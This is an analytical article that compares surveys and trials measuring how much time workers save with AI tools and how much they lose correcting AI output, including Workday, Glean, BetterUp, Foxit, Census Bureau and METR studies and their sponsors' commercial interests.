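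A trial at the clothing retailer Gap tested something closer to Workday's advice on how to organise work. Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, assigned 388 employees in pairs to write a one-page plan in 30 minutes. Half the pairs used Microsoft's Copilot assistant however they liked. The other half had to discuss the plan on a video call and then have Copilot draft it from the transcript. The 97 pairs given this procedure scored 10.7 out of 22 on average, against 15.6 for the others, and 26 of them produced no document, compared with four of the other pairs.

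The procedure may not fully explain the result, because the researchers ran the two conditions at different times of day, many pairs had trouble connecting to the call, and the AI model that graded the plans tended to give longer ones higher scores. Workday recommends agreed standards and named reviewers, not a compulsory script, so the result does not refute its advice, but it does show that rules about using AI can take up more time than they save.

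In a second exercise, employees worked alone after either ordinary instruction in Copilot or training that encouraged them to treat AI as a "thought partner". The average scores, 17.3 and 18.1 out of 20 respectively, were too close to rule out chance. More people got full marks after the thought-partner training (77% against 62%), but the researchers chose that comparison only after seeing how many had done so. In the thought-partner group, 55% of participants produced no document, compared with 37% in the other group, so its scores may come from the more capable or determined participants.

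### Workday's commercial interest

In its press release, Workday attributes the lost time to "generic" and "one-size-fits-all" AI tools, which is a different cause from the one in its report. Kazmaier, its head of product, says that too many tools leave users to deal with questions of trust and accuracy, and presents Workday's products as an alternative that spares customers from having to "fact-check every answer on their own".

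The survey cannot be used to compare generic tools with specialised ones because, as Axios noted, it does not name the products. Some of the poor output may have come from Workday's own software, since the survey covered only large employers and the company says that more than 65% of the Fortune 500 are customers.

Workday's blog contradicts its press release, calling rework "not a software problem" but one of people and how organisations operate. Workday sells software for managing personnel, so it can profit from either diagnosis. It also has a reason to present the problem as serious but curable, since customers who thought AI saved no time would not buy more of it. These commercial interests don't make the survey answers false, and the 37% is unflattering to a company that sells AI. They matter more when judging the remedies, which the survey did not test.

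Zapier's survey has a similar bias. The company sells AI orchestration software, which connects AI tools with other applications. Boulette reports that 97% of workers with access to such software say AI makes them more productive, compared with 77% of workers who have neither the software nor training or guidelines. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the software from the effect of everything else a well-equipped employer provides.

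Workday's explanation changed again with its March 2026 survey on moving information between computer systems. In *The Hidden Cost of Disconnected AI*, Brenner blames AI tools that are separate from a company's main software and says the solution "lives within the platform". The regional results only partly support this explanation. In Britain, only 22.5% of organisations have AI in their core systems, the lowest share in the study, and one in four employees loses at least a day a week to moving information around. But Australia and New Zealand have the highest share, 30.8%, and 89% of employees there spend significant time on the same work, more than in any other region. Brenner replies that the important difference is whether AI runs inside the workflow or beside it, but gives no figures comparing the two.

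## Other company surveys of time spent correcting AI output

Since September 2025, at least seven other companies have published surveys about poor AI output or the time people spend on it. Two of them, Glean and Foxit, reported both the hours respondents save and the hours they lose, so their results can be compared directly with Workday's 37%. The hours lost equal 58% of the hours saved in Glean's survey, and 94% and 106% for the two groups Foxit surveyed. Workday's figure is the lowest of the four, largely because Glean and Foxit counted more kinds of work as lost time.

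### Poor work received from colleagues

BetterUp, which sells workplace coaching, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab ran the survey that popularised the word "workslop". BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* describes an online survey of 1,150 full-time desk workers in the United States in September 2025. Forty percent had received workslop in the previous month. Fortune (2025) reported that just under half of it passed between colleagues at the same level, while 18% of respondents received it from people who report to them and 16% from managers or more senior staff. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* puts the time lost at one hour and 56 minutes per incident and estimates that workslop makes up 15.4% of the work people receive. It also reports that 53% of employees admit to sending it at least some of the time.

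BetterUp's question is the closest to Workday's, because both are about work received from somebody else. BetterUp combined the time lost with respondents' salaries and calculated a cost of $186 a month for each affected employee. In an organisation of 10,000 people with 40% affected, that is about $9 million a year. Some accounts leave out the word "affected". AB magazine, which the accountancy body ACCA publishes, gives the $186 as a cost per employee, but if all 10,000 employees lost that much, the annual cost would be $22 million.

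At an assumed wage of $45 an hour, the $186 is equivalent to about four hours a month for each affected worker, or just under an hour a week. Averaged over everyone, including the 60% who received no workslop, the loss is about 25 minutes a week, a third of the 75 minutes that Workday's figures imply. The large share of senior staff in Workday's sample may explain some of the gap.

AB magazine also reported BetterUp's finding that the nearly two hours people spend on each piece of workslop is only about 20 minutes more than they would have spent if the sender had not used AI. On that estimate, AI accounts for about 17% of the time, and the annual cost falls from $9 million to about $1.5 million. The same adjustment would cut Workday's 37% to about 6%.

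That figure is probably too low. Respondents had to guess how long they would have spent on a hypothetical document, and AI may also increase the number of poor documents, which a per-document figure leaves out. But this is the only one of these surveys that estimates how much correction work would exist without AI, and it suggests that a good part of Workday's 37% is the ordinary work of fixing what colleagues send.

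BetterUp and Stanford later extended the research to Canada and Britain. BetterUp's *Workslop* covers nearly 2,300 workers and leaders surveyed between September 2025 and March 2026, probably including the original 1,150. Among Canadian desk workers, 44% had received workslop in the past month and 55% admitted to sending it. Each incident still took about two hours. BetterUp estimates that workslop costs a Canadian organisation of 10,000 people more than C$12 million a year. This is very close to the American estimate of $9 million in Canadian dollars, so it may be a conversion rather than a new measurement.

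*ה-AI חסך לכם זמן?* ("Has AI saved you time?"), published by the Israeli news site Walla in November 2026, describes an international study in which about 66% of workers had to spend extra time checking colleagues' poor AI output. BetterUp found 40%, but it asked about a single month, and more workers would say yes to a question about a longer period. The higher figure therefore does not necessarily mean that the problem has grown. The share of workers affected also doesn't show how many hours each of them lost.

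Zety, which sells a tool for writing CVs, says in its *Rise of Workslop Report* that 66% of workers spend "up to 6 hours or more" a week correcting workslop. That phrase covers any amount of time, so the finding gives almost no information about how long they spend. All 1,000 American respondents had already encountered workslop, so the survey can't show how common it is either. More usefully, the survey found that 49% of them fix poor AI work themselves instead of rejecting it or raising it with someone senior, which would help to hide the lost time from employers.

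### People's own AI output

Other companies asked about correcting AI output in general, which for most people means output they asked for themselves, and got much larger numbers. Zapier (2026) reported that its 1,100 American respondents spend an average of 4.5 hours a week revising, correcting and sometimes completely redoing AI output. Zapier counts fact-checking, rephrasing and restructuring as revision, so the 4.5 hours includes checking and some editing that people would also do to their own first drafts.

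Fifty-eight percent of respondents spend at least three hours a week revising AI output and 35% spend at least five, so the typical respondent spends between three and five hours. The 11% who spend ten hours or more raise the average and account for at least a quarter of all the time lost. Only 2% generally have nothing to revise.

Besides lost time, 74% of Zapier's respondents reported at least one bad consequence of poor AI output. ITPro's *Workers are wasting half a day each week fixing AI ‘workslop’* lists the main ones as work that clients or managers rejected (28%), security incidents (27%) and customer complaints (25%). Even so, 92% of respondents said AI made them more productive.

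Tech.co, a website that reviews business technology, asked 300 owners and senior executives of small and medium-sized firms, which Workday left out, about their use of AI. *Survey* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that they spend an average of 16 minutes reviewing, editing or fact-checking for every hour they use AI. This is 26% of the time spent using AI, although the headline describes it as 26% of "AI time savings". Someone who uses AI for five hours a week would spend 80 minutes on review, which is a third of the time saved if AI saves four hours and 13% if it saves ten.

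A large share of AI time spent on review can be a sign that AI is saving a lot of time. Suppose a report used to take a day, and now a tool writes it in five minutes and its owner reviews it for 55. Review takes up 92% of that hour, but the owner has still saved most of a day. Mousicos found some support for this. Of the respondents who spent less than five minutes per hour on review, 59% saved only two hours a week. Of those who saved more than 20 hours a week, 13% spent 55 minutes or more of each hour on review, though this second group must be small because the survey had 300 respondents.

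Foxit, which makes PDF software, published the least favorable result. Its *Research Finds 89% of Executives Say AI Boosts Productivity* (2026) reported in March that, after subtracting the time spent checking AI output, executives gain 16 minutes a week and other staff lose 14. According to IT Brief New Zealand, Sapio Research surveyed 400 executives and 1,000 desk-based staff in Britain and the United States about their work with documents. The executives estimated that AI saves them 4.6 hours a week and that they spend four hours and 20 minutes validating its output. The other staff reported saving 3.6 hours and, according to TechRadar, spending three hours and 50 minutes on checks. TechRadar mistakenly reported their 14-minute loss as a gain.

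Foxit's subtraction is correct only if respondents left checking out of their estimates of time saved. If most of them compared how long whole tasks took before and after AI, Foxit counted the checking twice, and the desk-based staff actually gain about 3.6 hours a week. Foxit's figures are a lower limit on the net saving, provided the respondents' estimates are accurate.

### Glean's 37%

*The Work AI Index 2026* (Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 6,000 full-time workers for Glean, which sells a platform that connects AI tools to a company's own information. All of them did most of their work on a computer. Half were in the United States, and a quarter each were in Britain and Australia. They answered between December 2025 and January 2026, a month or two after Workday's survey, and Glean published the results in June 2026.

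The respondents said that AI saves them about 11 hours a week. They also spend 6.4 hours a week on what Glean calls botsitting, meaning the work of making AI usable:

- 2.3 hours giving AI the context it needs, such as which version of a file is current
- 2.2 hours supervising its output
- 1.7 hours debugging its mistakes
- 0.2 hours on other tasks, including switching between tools and cleaning up AI work after it has been passed on

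Glean says that botsitting takes up 37% of workers' AI time. Workday's figure is also 37%, but this is a coincidence, because Glean divides by the time people spend with AI and Workday divides by the time AI saves. If 6.4 hours is 37% of the total, respondents spend about 17.3 hours a week with AI. They spend another 36% (6.2 hours) using it to produce work and the remaining 27% (4.7 hours) learning about the tools and building AI agents. Dividing the 6.4 hours of botsitting by the 11 hours saved, as Workday would, gives 58%. Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable* likewise says that more than half of the saved time comes back in another form.

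One ratio can change without the other changing. If Glean's respondents had saved 22 hours instead of 11 with the same amount of botsitting, botsitting would still be 37% of their AI time but only 29% of the time they saved.

It is unclear how much of the 11 hours is left after botsitting. If respondents ignored botsitting when they estimated their savings, their net saving is 4.6 hours. Paul Leonardi, who co-wrote the study, seems to think they did ignore it. He said in the Miami Herald's *AI is cutting hours of office work* that most people don't realise how much time they spend working on the tools to get the savings they report. Subtracting the time spent learning and building agents as well would leave nothing, since the total with botsitting is 11.1 hours. But some of that time is an investment, because people don't need to relearn a tool every week.

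Glean may have calculated the 11 hours from respondents' estimate that AI automates 27% of their output, since 27% of a forty-hour week is 10.8 hours. If so, it assumed that automating 27% of the output saves 27% of the time.

Hinds and colleagues regard some botsitting as productive, such as checking important output and adding knowledge that the tool could not have had. People who said AI had improved both their productivity and the quality of their work spent 40% of their AI time botsitting, compared with 33% for those who reported the least benefit.

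### How much time AI saves in the first place

The share of saved time lost to corrections depends on how much time AI saves, and the surveys' estimates of that vary even more than their estimates of correction time. Workday's figures imply an average saving of about 3.4 hours a week. Foxit's two groups reported saving 3.6 and 4.6 hours, the leaders in BetterUp's latest survey 6.5, and Glean's respondents 11. The 4.5 hours of revision in Zapier's survey would be 41% of the saving that Glean reports but 132% of the one Workday's figures imply.

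Boston Consulting Group's *AI at Work* (2026) found larger time savings than Workday did in a similar population. It covers 11,749 white-collar staff in 14 markets. Of those who use AI at least several times a week, 52% save eight hours or more. The share is 42% among staff who manage nobody, 52% among managers and 60% among leaders. At most 15% of Workday's respondents can have saved that much, because the other 85% reported saving one to seven hours.

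Both companies surveyed people at firms with at least $100 million in revenue, and most of Workday's respondents were also frequent users, so differences between the samples explain little of the gap. AI tools improved in the months between the surveys, and the two companies may have offered different answer ranges. But a gap this wide suggests that people do not know well how much time AI saves them.

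BCG asked whether AI had increased the time people spend reviewing and correcting its output, and 52% agreed while 25% disagreed. It published no figure for hours of rework. In its press release (BCG, 2026), BCG claims that almost half of the people surveyed now spend more time overseeing AI than doing the work. In the survey, however, 47% agreed only that their role had shifted towards managing and directing AI, which could mean a change of a few hours a week.

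Christian Cawley's TechRadar article *Workers are spending more time correcting AI-generated content than doing actual work* (October 2026) makes a similar claim in its headline, but none of the surveys in the table below supports it. Glean's comes closest, with botsitting taking slightly more of workers' AI time (37%) than using AI to produce work (36%). But the 6.4 hours a week spent botsitting are only 16% of a forty-hour week, and correcting output is only part of botsitting.

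### Why the figures differ

The table shows what each company counted as lost time and what the loss is a share of.

| Survey | Time lost | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workday | Correcting poor AI output from others, about 1.25 hours a week | Time saved, about 3.4 hours a week | 37% |
| BetterUp | Dealing with workslop from others, 1 hour 56 minutes per incident | No total | None |
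| Zapier | Revising, correcting and redoing AI output, 4.5 hours a week | A forty-hour week | 11% |
| Mousicos (Tech.co) | Reviewing, editing and fact-checking, 16 minutes | One hour of AI use | 26% |
| Hinds and colleagues (Glean) | Botsitting, 6.4 hours a week | Time spent with AI, about 17.3 hours a week | 37% |
| Hinds and colleagues (Glean) | Botsitting, 6.4 hours a week | Time saved, 11 hours a week | 58% |
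| Foxit, executives | Checking, 4 hours 20 minutes a week | Time saved, 4.6 hours a week | 94% |
| Foxit, other staff | Checking, 3 hours 50 minutes a week | Time saved, 3.6 hours a week | 106% |
| BCG | No hours, but 52% report more reviewing and correcting | Time saved, 8 hours or more a week for 52% of regular users | None |

The time lost depends most on whose output people are fixing. People asked about work from others reported losing roughly 25 minutes a week in BetterUp's survey and 75 minutes in Workday's, while those asked about AI output in general, or about their own use of AI, reported losing between four and six and a half hours.

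Glean's survey has the same pattern within a single sample. Its respondents spend only 0.2 hours (12 minutes) a week on cleanup and switching tools combined, and separate questions give a similar result. About 30% clean up AI-assisted work at least weekly, and each incident takes around 20 minutes. Even if one in ten respondents does this every day, the average is about 15 minutes a week. BetterUp's respondents reported almost two hours per incident, perhaps because they were thinking of the worst work they had received that month, while Glean's included small fixes.

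The share of saved time that is lost also depends heavily on what counts as lost time. In Glean's breakdown, debugging and the small "other" category, which together are the closest match to rework, take up 1.9 of the 11 hours saved, or 17%. Adding supervision, which is mostly checking, raises the loss to 37%, and adding the time spent giving AI context raises it to 58%. The match between the 37% and Workday's figure is another coincidence, because Glean's figure is mostly about people's own AI output and Workday asked about other people's.

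The samples differ too. A third of Glean's respondents worked in IT, and Hinds and colleagues acknowledge that their sample has more senior staff, technology workers and AI users than the working population. BetterUp surveyed American desk workers, and Tech.co surveyed business owners and executives. Foxit asked about work with documents, where a wrong figure or clause can be serious, so people have good reason to check carefully.

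Each sponsor's explanation also tends to fit what it sells. BetterUp, a coaching company, attributes workslop to blanket orders to use AI, overwork and a loss of trust, and recommends better communication from leaders. Zapier recommends the orchestration software it sells. BCG, which advises companies on reorganising, recommends redesigning work from end to end.

Glean's press release *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026) attributes botsitting to a lack of context, which Glean's platform supplies. Giving AI context is also the largest item in its definition of botsitting, so the definition increases the size of the problem that Glean offers to solve. Glean's own data suggest that the benefit of supplying context is modest. People whose AI tools can reach the information they need spend "9% less" of their AI time botsitting. That is about 35 minutes a week if Glean means 9% of the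 botsitting, or an hour and a half if it means nine percentage points of AI time.

The surveys agree that most people who use AI at work feel more productive and that correcting its output still takes a noticeable amount of their time. Seven companies with different questions and samples are unlikely to have found this by chance, so Workday's result is not just a product of its wording. However, the share of saved time that people lose varies between surveys and does not cluster around 37%.

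The agreement among the surveys does not show that the hours are accurate either. All of the surveys rely on self-reports, so if people generally overestimate how much time AI saves them, more surveys will repeat the error. Most of the sponsors, like Workday, also benefit if the problem looks serious but fixable, and they have less reason to publish a survey that finds rework is trivial. Academics co-authored the BetterUp and Glean studies and may have improved the questions, but both studies still relied on respondents' estimates.

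### AI work that nobody checked

A low figure for rework can mean that AI output is good, or that people aren't checking it. Glean's survey suggests that a lot of it goes unchecked. Hinds and colleagues define "botshitting" as passing on AI work that you have not verified, do not fully understand or could not defend, and they report that 69% of AI users admit to it.

The 69% overstates unreviewed work, because Glean also counts people for using AI tools that their employer has not approved (38%), using approved tools in ways that break the rules (37%) or blaming AI for their own mistakes (28%). In answer to narrower questions, which are more informative, 41% said they sometimes deliver AI work that they could not explain if asked, 39% that they sometimes deliver work they have not fully checked, and 12% that they knowingly deliver output they believe is wrong. These are admissions of poor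 conduct, so the true shares may be higher.

Academic research has found similar problems. Lockey and Gillespie (2025), in *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*, reported that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. They give the example of Deloitte Australia, which apologised to the federal government after a A$440,000 report was found to contain several AI-generated errors that nobody had caught before the work was used.

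A hypothetical example shows how much the amount of checking can affect a figure like Workday's. Two teams each save 30 hours by having AI write 100 documents, 20 of which contain a mistake that takes half an hour to fix. One team checks every document and spends ten hours on rework, a third of the time saved. The other checks one document in four, finds five of the mistakes and spends two and a half hours on rework, or 8%. The second team looks far more efficient, but it has sent out 15 faulty documents. If a client or another department has to fix them, that time will not appear in the team's figures.

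In Glean's survey, 79% of respondents who reported gains in both productivity and quality from AI had caught and fixed an AI error in the previous month, compared with 64% of those who reported the least benefit. The first group may check more carefully, or they may use AI more and so come across more errors.

However, people who handle a lot of AI output can spend hours correcting it and still let a good deal through unchecked. Respondents who felt worn out by AI spent 43% of their AI time botsitting, and 95% admitted to at least one of the behaviours counted in Glean's 69% figure. Among those who did not feel worn out, the figures were 34% and 55%. Heavy users also do more botsitting than light users and are more than twice as likely to deliver work they can't explain (54% against 24%).

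## Surveys of the whole working population

Central banks, a government statistics agency and university economists have also asked workers how much time AI saves them. Unlike the companies, they have no AI products or advice to sell, and they try to represent all workers, not only those at large firms that already use AI. Their surveys support Workday's finding that most AI users save some time, but in the best American data only 46% to 61% of users reported saving one to seven hours, compared with 85% of Workday's respondents.

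### The Census Bureau's survey

In March 2026 the US Census Bureau asked workers whether they had used AI on the job for any of 11 tasks, such as writing, searching for information and coding. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* reports that 55% had. Of these, 24% had used it every day in the past week, 46% on at least one day and 30% not at all, so about 38% of all workers had used AI in the past week. The bureau asked this group how many more hours they would have needed to finish their work without AI:

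| Answer | Share of past-week users |
|---|---|
| Needed extra time because of AI | 3% |
| No time saved | 10% |
| Less than one hour | 25% |
| One to two hours | 31% |
| Three to four hours | 15% |
| More than four hours | 15% |

The bureau's summary does not give the period the hours cover, but a week is the natural reading. The 31% and the first 15% certainly fall within Workday's range, for a total of 46%. The share would rise to 61% if no one who saved more than four hours saved more than seven, but some will have. Even at 61%, fewer than one in four of all American workers saved an hour or more.

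The sample is large and does not depend on people signing up for paid surveys. The U.S. Census Bureau's *New Data Tables Released From Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey* (2026) gives its size as about 136,000 households. PolicyRisk, a website that summarised the official notice, says that the bureau invites households by post from its master address list and expects about 13,600 responses per round. That would be a response rate of around 10%, so people who like answering government surveys could still distort the results.

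### Why Workday's share is higher

The two surveys differ most in the share of users who saved little or no time. In the Census survey, 38% of users saved less than an hour, saved nothing or lost time, compared with at most 15% of Workday's respondents.

This is partly because Workday's respondents were unusually senior and all worked for large employers. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that American managers and professionals are the most likely to use AI. Large employers may also buy better tools. Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) used a March 2026 survey of 2,021 American adults and found that, among employed users, 76% of those with a subscription from their employer used AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks, compared with 38% of those on free versions.

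Differences in how often people use AI explain only a small difference in time saved. Forty-six percent of the employees in Workday's survey use AI daily, compared with about 34% of people who had used it in the past week in the Census Bureau's survey. According to the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025), 33.5% of daily users saved four hours or more in a week, compared with 11.5% of people who used AI on one day. At those rates, raising the share of daily users by 12 percentage points would raise the share saving four hours or more by less than three points.

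The wording of the questions also affects the answers. Workday asked how much time AI saves each week, which prompts people to think of a typical or good week, while the Census Bureau asked about one particular week, which for some respondents will have been a bad one. The Bureau also defined AI to include machine learning and voice recognition, so a worker who only dictated a few messages could count as a user who saved almost no time.

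A third survey, *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), suggests how large these effects are. It asked workers in the United States and six European countries about generative AI only (tools such as ChatGPT that produce text, images, audio or video). Of the users, 22% saved less than an hour in the past week, 21% saved one hour, 40% saved two to three hours, and 17% saved four or more. That puts between 61% and 78% in Workday's range. Workday's 85% is seven points above the higher figure, but a sample full of senior staff at large firms could account for that gap. The 85% is therefore believable for the people Workday surveyed, but not for workers, or even AI users, in general.

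Some independent surveys found smaller savings than Workday, but economists at the European Central Bank found similar savings using a monthly survey of about 20,000 people in 11 euro area countries. Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026) reported that the median user saves three hours a week, or 7.7% of median working time. This is close to the average of 3.4 hours that Workday's figures imply. Managers reported the greatest savings, which supports the idea that Workday's senior sample raised its results. Coding saved almost eight hours a week, but only about 8% of workers used AI for it. More common uses, such as research and writing, saved much less.

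The ECB economists estimated that AI saves about 3.8% of working hours across all workers, including those who do not use it. Bick and colleagues found 1.4% for the six European countries in their own survey. The two estimates cover different sets of countries, and the ECB economists found that 52% of workers used AI, compared with 32% in the other survey. The ECB economists also based their estimate on the median user, while Bick and colleagues counted any saving above four hours as five hours. Still, one estimate is nearly three times the other, so self-reported savings are imprecise even when there is no commercial interest.

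### The tracker of American workers

Three of the economists behind *Mind the Gap*, Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, also run a quarterly tracker of generative AI use in the United States. Each round covers about 5,000 adults aged 18 to 64 from a commercial online panel. The panel is not a random sample, so the economists weight the answers to match official data on age, education, occupation and other characteristics. The weighted results also come close to official figures on measures not used in the weighting, such as earnings.

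FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that 39.2% of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the past week by the second quarter of 2026. In the same quarter, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, the time saved came to 2.2% of all the hours that employed people worked. Since people who do not use AI count as saving nothing, all of that time belongs to the 39.2%:

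2.2% ÷ 39.2% ≈ 5.6% of users' working hours

In a forty-hour week, 5.6% is 2.2 hours. This estimate divides the share of all hours saved by the share of workers who use AI, which assumes that users and other workers have equally long weeks. In November 2024, 21.8% of workers had used AI in the past week and the saving was 1.4% of all hours, so the same method gives 6.4%. The St. Louis Fed got 5.4% by working directly from users' answers. If the method is also a percentage point too high for 2026, users save a little under two hours a week.

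The scoring in the international survey, by contrast, lowers the estimate, because Bick and colleagues counted "less than 1 hour" as zero and "more than 4 hours" as five. Counting the lowest answer as half an hour would add about seven minutes to the average. If the 17% who gave the highest answer each saved eight hours, the average would rise by about half an hour. A figure between two and two and a half hours is therefore reasonable if people judge their savings correctly, but the timed evidence in the next section gives reason to doubt that they do.

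| Survey | Time saved per AI user per week |
|---|---|
| Workday, before rework | About 3.4 hours |
| Workday, after rework | About 2.1 hours |
| U.S. Census Bureau, from the midpoints of the answers | About 1.9 to 2.3 hours |
| Bick and colleagues, US tracker | About 2.2 hours |
| ECB, reported by Cyprus Mail | 3 hours (median) |

For the Census row, the lower figure counts "more than four hours" as five and the higher one counts it as eight.

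The tracker also helps explain why Glean's respondents reported saving 11 hours a week. According to the FRED Blog, workers used generative AI in 6.3% of all work hours, or about 6.4 hours a week per user. Glean's respondents used AI for about 17.3 hours a week and reported saving about 38 minutes per hour of use, compared with 21 minutes in the tracker.

The tracker may overstate how many people use AI. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the Federal Reserve's household survey in October 2025 found that only one in four workers used generative AI on the job. A lower rate of use would reduce the total time saved across the economy, but not necessarily the time saved per user.

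### Whether the answers already subtract corrections

The tracker's estimate of 2.2 hours almost matches Workday's net figure of 2.1. Whether the two are comparable depends on which corrections each leaves out.

The tracker first reminds respondents how many hours they worked last week. It then asks them to "imagine that LAST WEEK you did not have access to Generative AI", and to estimate how many more hours the same amount of work would have taken. In the slide deck example, the analyst spent four hours on the deck, including two fixing the tool's mistakes, and would have needed ten without the tool. The correct answer is six, which already accounts for the time spent prompting, checking and correcting, though the question mentions none of these.

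The tracker would record a saving of six hours for the pair, when the real saving is three, because it does not subtract the three hours that the colleague spends repairing the deck. If the colleague doesn't use AI, the tracker records a saving of zero. A colleague who does use AI would have to imagine personally working without it, but the analyst's faulty deck would still arrive. Even a colleague who imagined an office entirely without AI could not report a loss, because the lowest answer is "less than 1 hour".

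Figures from this kind of question are therefore already reduced by the time people spend on their own corrections, but not by the time others spend on repairs left to them. Subtracting Foxit's four hours of checking or Glean's 6.4 hours of botsitting from the tracker's 2.2 hours would count the same work twice. Workday's rework question was about output received from others, so its 1.25 hours can in principle be subtracted, which leaves a little under an hour. Subtracting BetterUp's 25 minutes instead leaves about 1.8 hours. Both results are rough, because Workday's and BetterUp's respondents probably receive more AI-written documents than the average worker does. The near match between 2.2 and 2.1 is a coincidence, because Workday had already subtracted time for work that the tracker does not subtract.

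Workday's question about savings left respondents to decide whether to subtract the time they spent on corrections. The tracker's wording makes people more likely to subtract it, which may be another reason the savings it reports are lower than Workday's 3.4 hours.

The wording can overstate the time saved, because it counts how long work would have taken by hand even if nobody would have done that work without AI. Someone who has AI write a long appendix that no reader needs might truthfully say that it would have taken five more hours, although AI has saved none. The question also gives people who lost time no way to say so, but this matters less because only 3% of people in the Census survey needed extra time. If each of them lost two hours, the average saving would fall by about four minutes.

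### Saved time taken as leisure

Even when AI really does save time, people may not get more work done. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), Suh and Oh, economists at the Bank of Korea, looked for extra output and did not find it where they expected. They surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025. They asked how many hours people actually worked, excluding breaks and idle time, and how generative AI had changed the time each of their main tasks took. Respondents then rated their current output on each task against a baseline of 100 before they used AI.

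Among the 37.4% of workers who had used AI in the past week, working time fell by an average of 3.8%, or about an hour and a half in a forty-hour week. Roughly half reported little or no change, while a small group saved more than 20%. People who saved a lot of time did not report larger gains in output than people who saved none. The correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one.

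Suh and Oh conclude that workers mostly take the time they save as leisure on the job. An employee with a fixed amount to produce finishes sooner and slows down, and the employer sees no difference. This explanation competes with rework to account for why saved hours do not appear as output. It also fits their finding that people who saved more time reported a larger rise in job satisfaction, even after adjusting for changes in output.

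The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Suppose AI makes two workers 10% more productive. One works the same hours, produces 10% more and reports no time saved. The other produces the same amount in less time and reports no extra output. Across these two workers, more time saved goes with less extra output, even though both are more productive. Total output can therefore rise substantially even when the correlation is near zero. Errors in people's estimates would also push the correlation towards zero.

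The direct measure of leisure is more useful. Among users, the share of time at work spent on leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points, or about half an hour in a forty-hour week, which is roughly a third of the hour and a half they saved. The rest may have gone into other tasks, extra output or shorter days.

Leisure also fails to explain why 36.1% of users said their output had fallen, since somebody who finishes the usual work early still produces the usual amount. Of these users, 40.4% said they were not yet used to the tools. Suh and Oh allow for such cases in their model, in which AI changes a worker's efficiency at a task from τ to:

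(1 + α)τ − κ

Here α is the improvement from AI and κ is the friction it adds through prompting, verification and coordination. If a writer produces four pages an hour and α is 0.5, AI adds two pages an hour before friction. The writer's speed rises to five pages an hour if friction takes away one page, but falls to three if it takes away three. AI helps only when the gain, ατ, is larger than κ. Suh and Oh did not ask how long people spend on corrections, so they could not measure κ or compare it with leisure.

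Leisure and rework can both reduce output, but at different points. The Korean question, like the tracker's, covers the whole time a task takes, so the 3.8% already accounts for the time people spend on their own corrections. Leisure and repairs by colleagues still have to be subtracted. If the analyst saves six hours and relaxes for two, while the colleague spends three on repairs, the employer gains one hour of extra work.

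Estimates of AI's effect on the economy usually leave out both losses. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming assume that workers spend every saved hour producing more. Weighting the hours saved in November 2024 by wages, they find that AI added the equivalent of 2.1% more labour. They multiply this by 0.57, labour's share of production costs in the work AI affects, to get a potential productivity gain of 1.2%. If workers took a third of the saved time as leisure, as the Korean figures suggest, the gain would be 0.8%, before subtracting any time colleagues spent fixing AI output.

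## Experiments and records of actual work

In all of these surveys, workers had to guess how long their work would have taken without AI. Experiments can measure this by having people do some tasks with AI and similar tasks without it. In the best-known experiment, from early 2025, AI made experienced programmers about 19% slower, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. A later trial suggests that AI saves time, and experiments on office work found that it did, though sometimes with more wrong answers. Employment records and activity logs cover far more people, but they show only the possible effects of rework on the working week, not how long the rework takes.

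### The METR trial of 2025

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran the trial between February and June 2025. It recruited 16 programmers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and modify. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, asked the developers to list real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and to forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. They did 110 tasks without AI. On the other 136, they were free to use it or to ignore it if they thought it wouldn't help. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor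 with AI built in, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of the time.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had forecast that AI would cut the time by 24%, and after the trial they still thought it had saved them 20%. The economists and machine-learning researchers whom METR asked for predictions expected even larger savings, of 39% and 38% respectively.

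The developers recorded their own times, but they only had to note how long a task had just taken, not how long it would have taken without AI. They were fairly good at telling long tasks from short ones in advance, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, but they misjudged the effect of AI.

At the trial's average, a task that needs an hour without AI took 71 minutes with it. A developer who believes that AI cut the time by 20% will think the task would otherwise have taken 89 minutes, and will report in a survey that AI saved 18 minutes when it actually added 11.

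If office workers made errors of that size, the errors would be many times larger than the savings in Workday's survey. They probably don't, because METR chose people for whom AI had little to add. The developers knew their own code extremely well, and Becker and colleagues found some evidence that AI slowed them more on familiar kinds of task. Some developers said AI helped them on unfamiliar tasks, and one who was using a programming tool for the first time thought it had saved three hours. The trial shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI saves them time, but its results can't be used to correct the figures in other surveys.

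### How much of the slowdown was correction

METR also labelled screen recordings of the developers at work, in steps of about ten seconds. In the 44 usable recordings of tasks done with AI, the developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Three-quarters said they read every line of AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it.

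Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took 9% of the time, or a little over six minutes of the 71-minute task. Without it, the task would still have taken 65 minutes, five more than by hand. The rest of the slowdown must have come from activities such as writing prompts, waiting for answers and sitting idle. But 9% is a low estimate of the time lost to poor output. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then deleted the result and wrote the code by hand. Much of an hour like that would count as prompting, waiting or debugging rather than reviewing or cleaning up.

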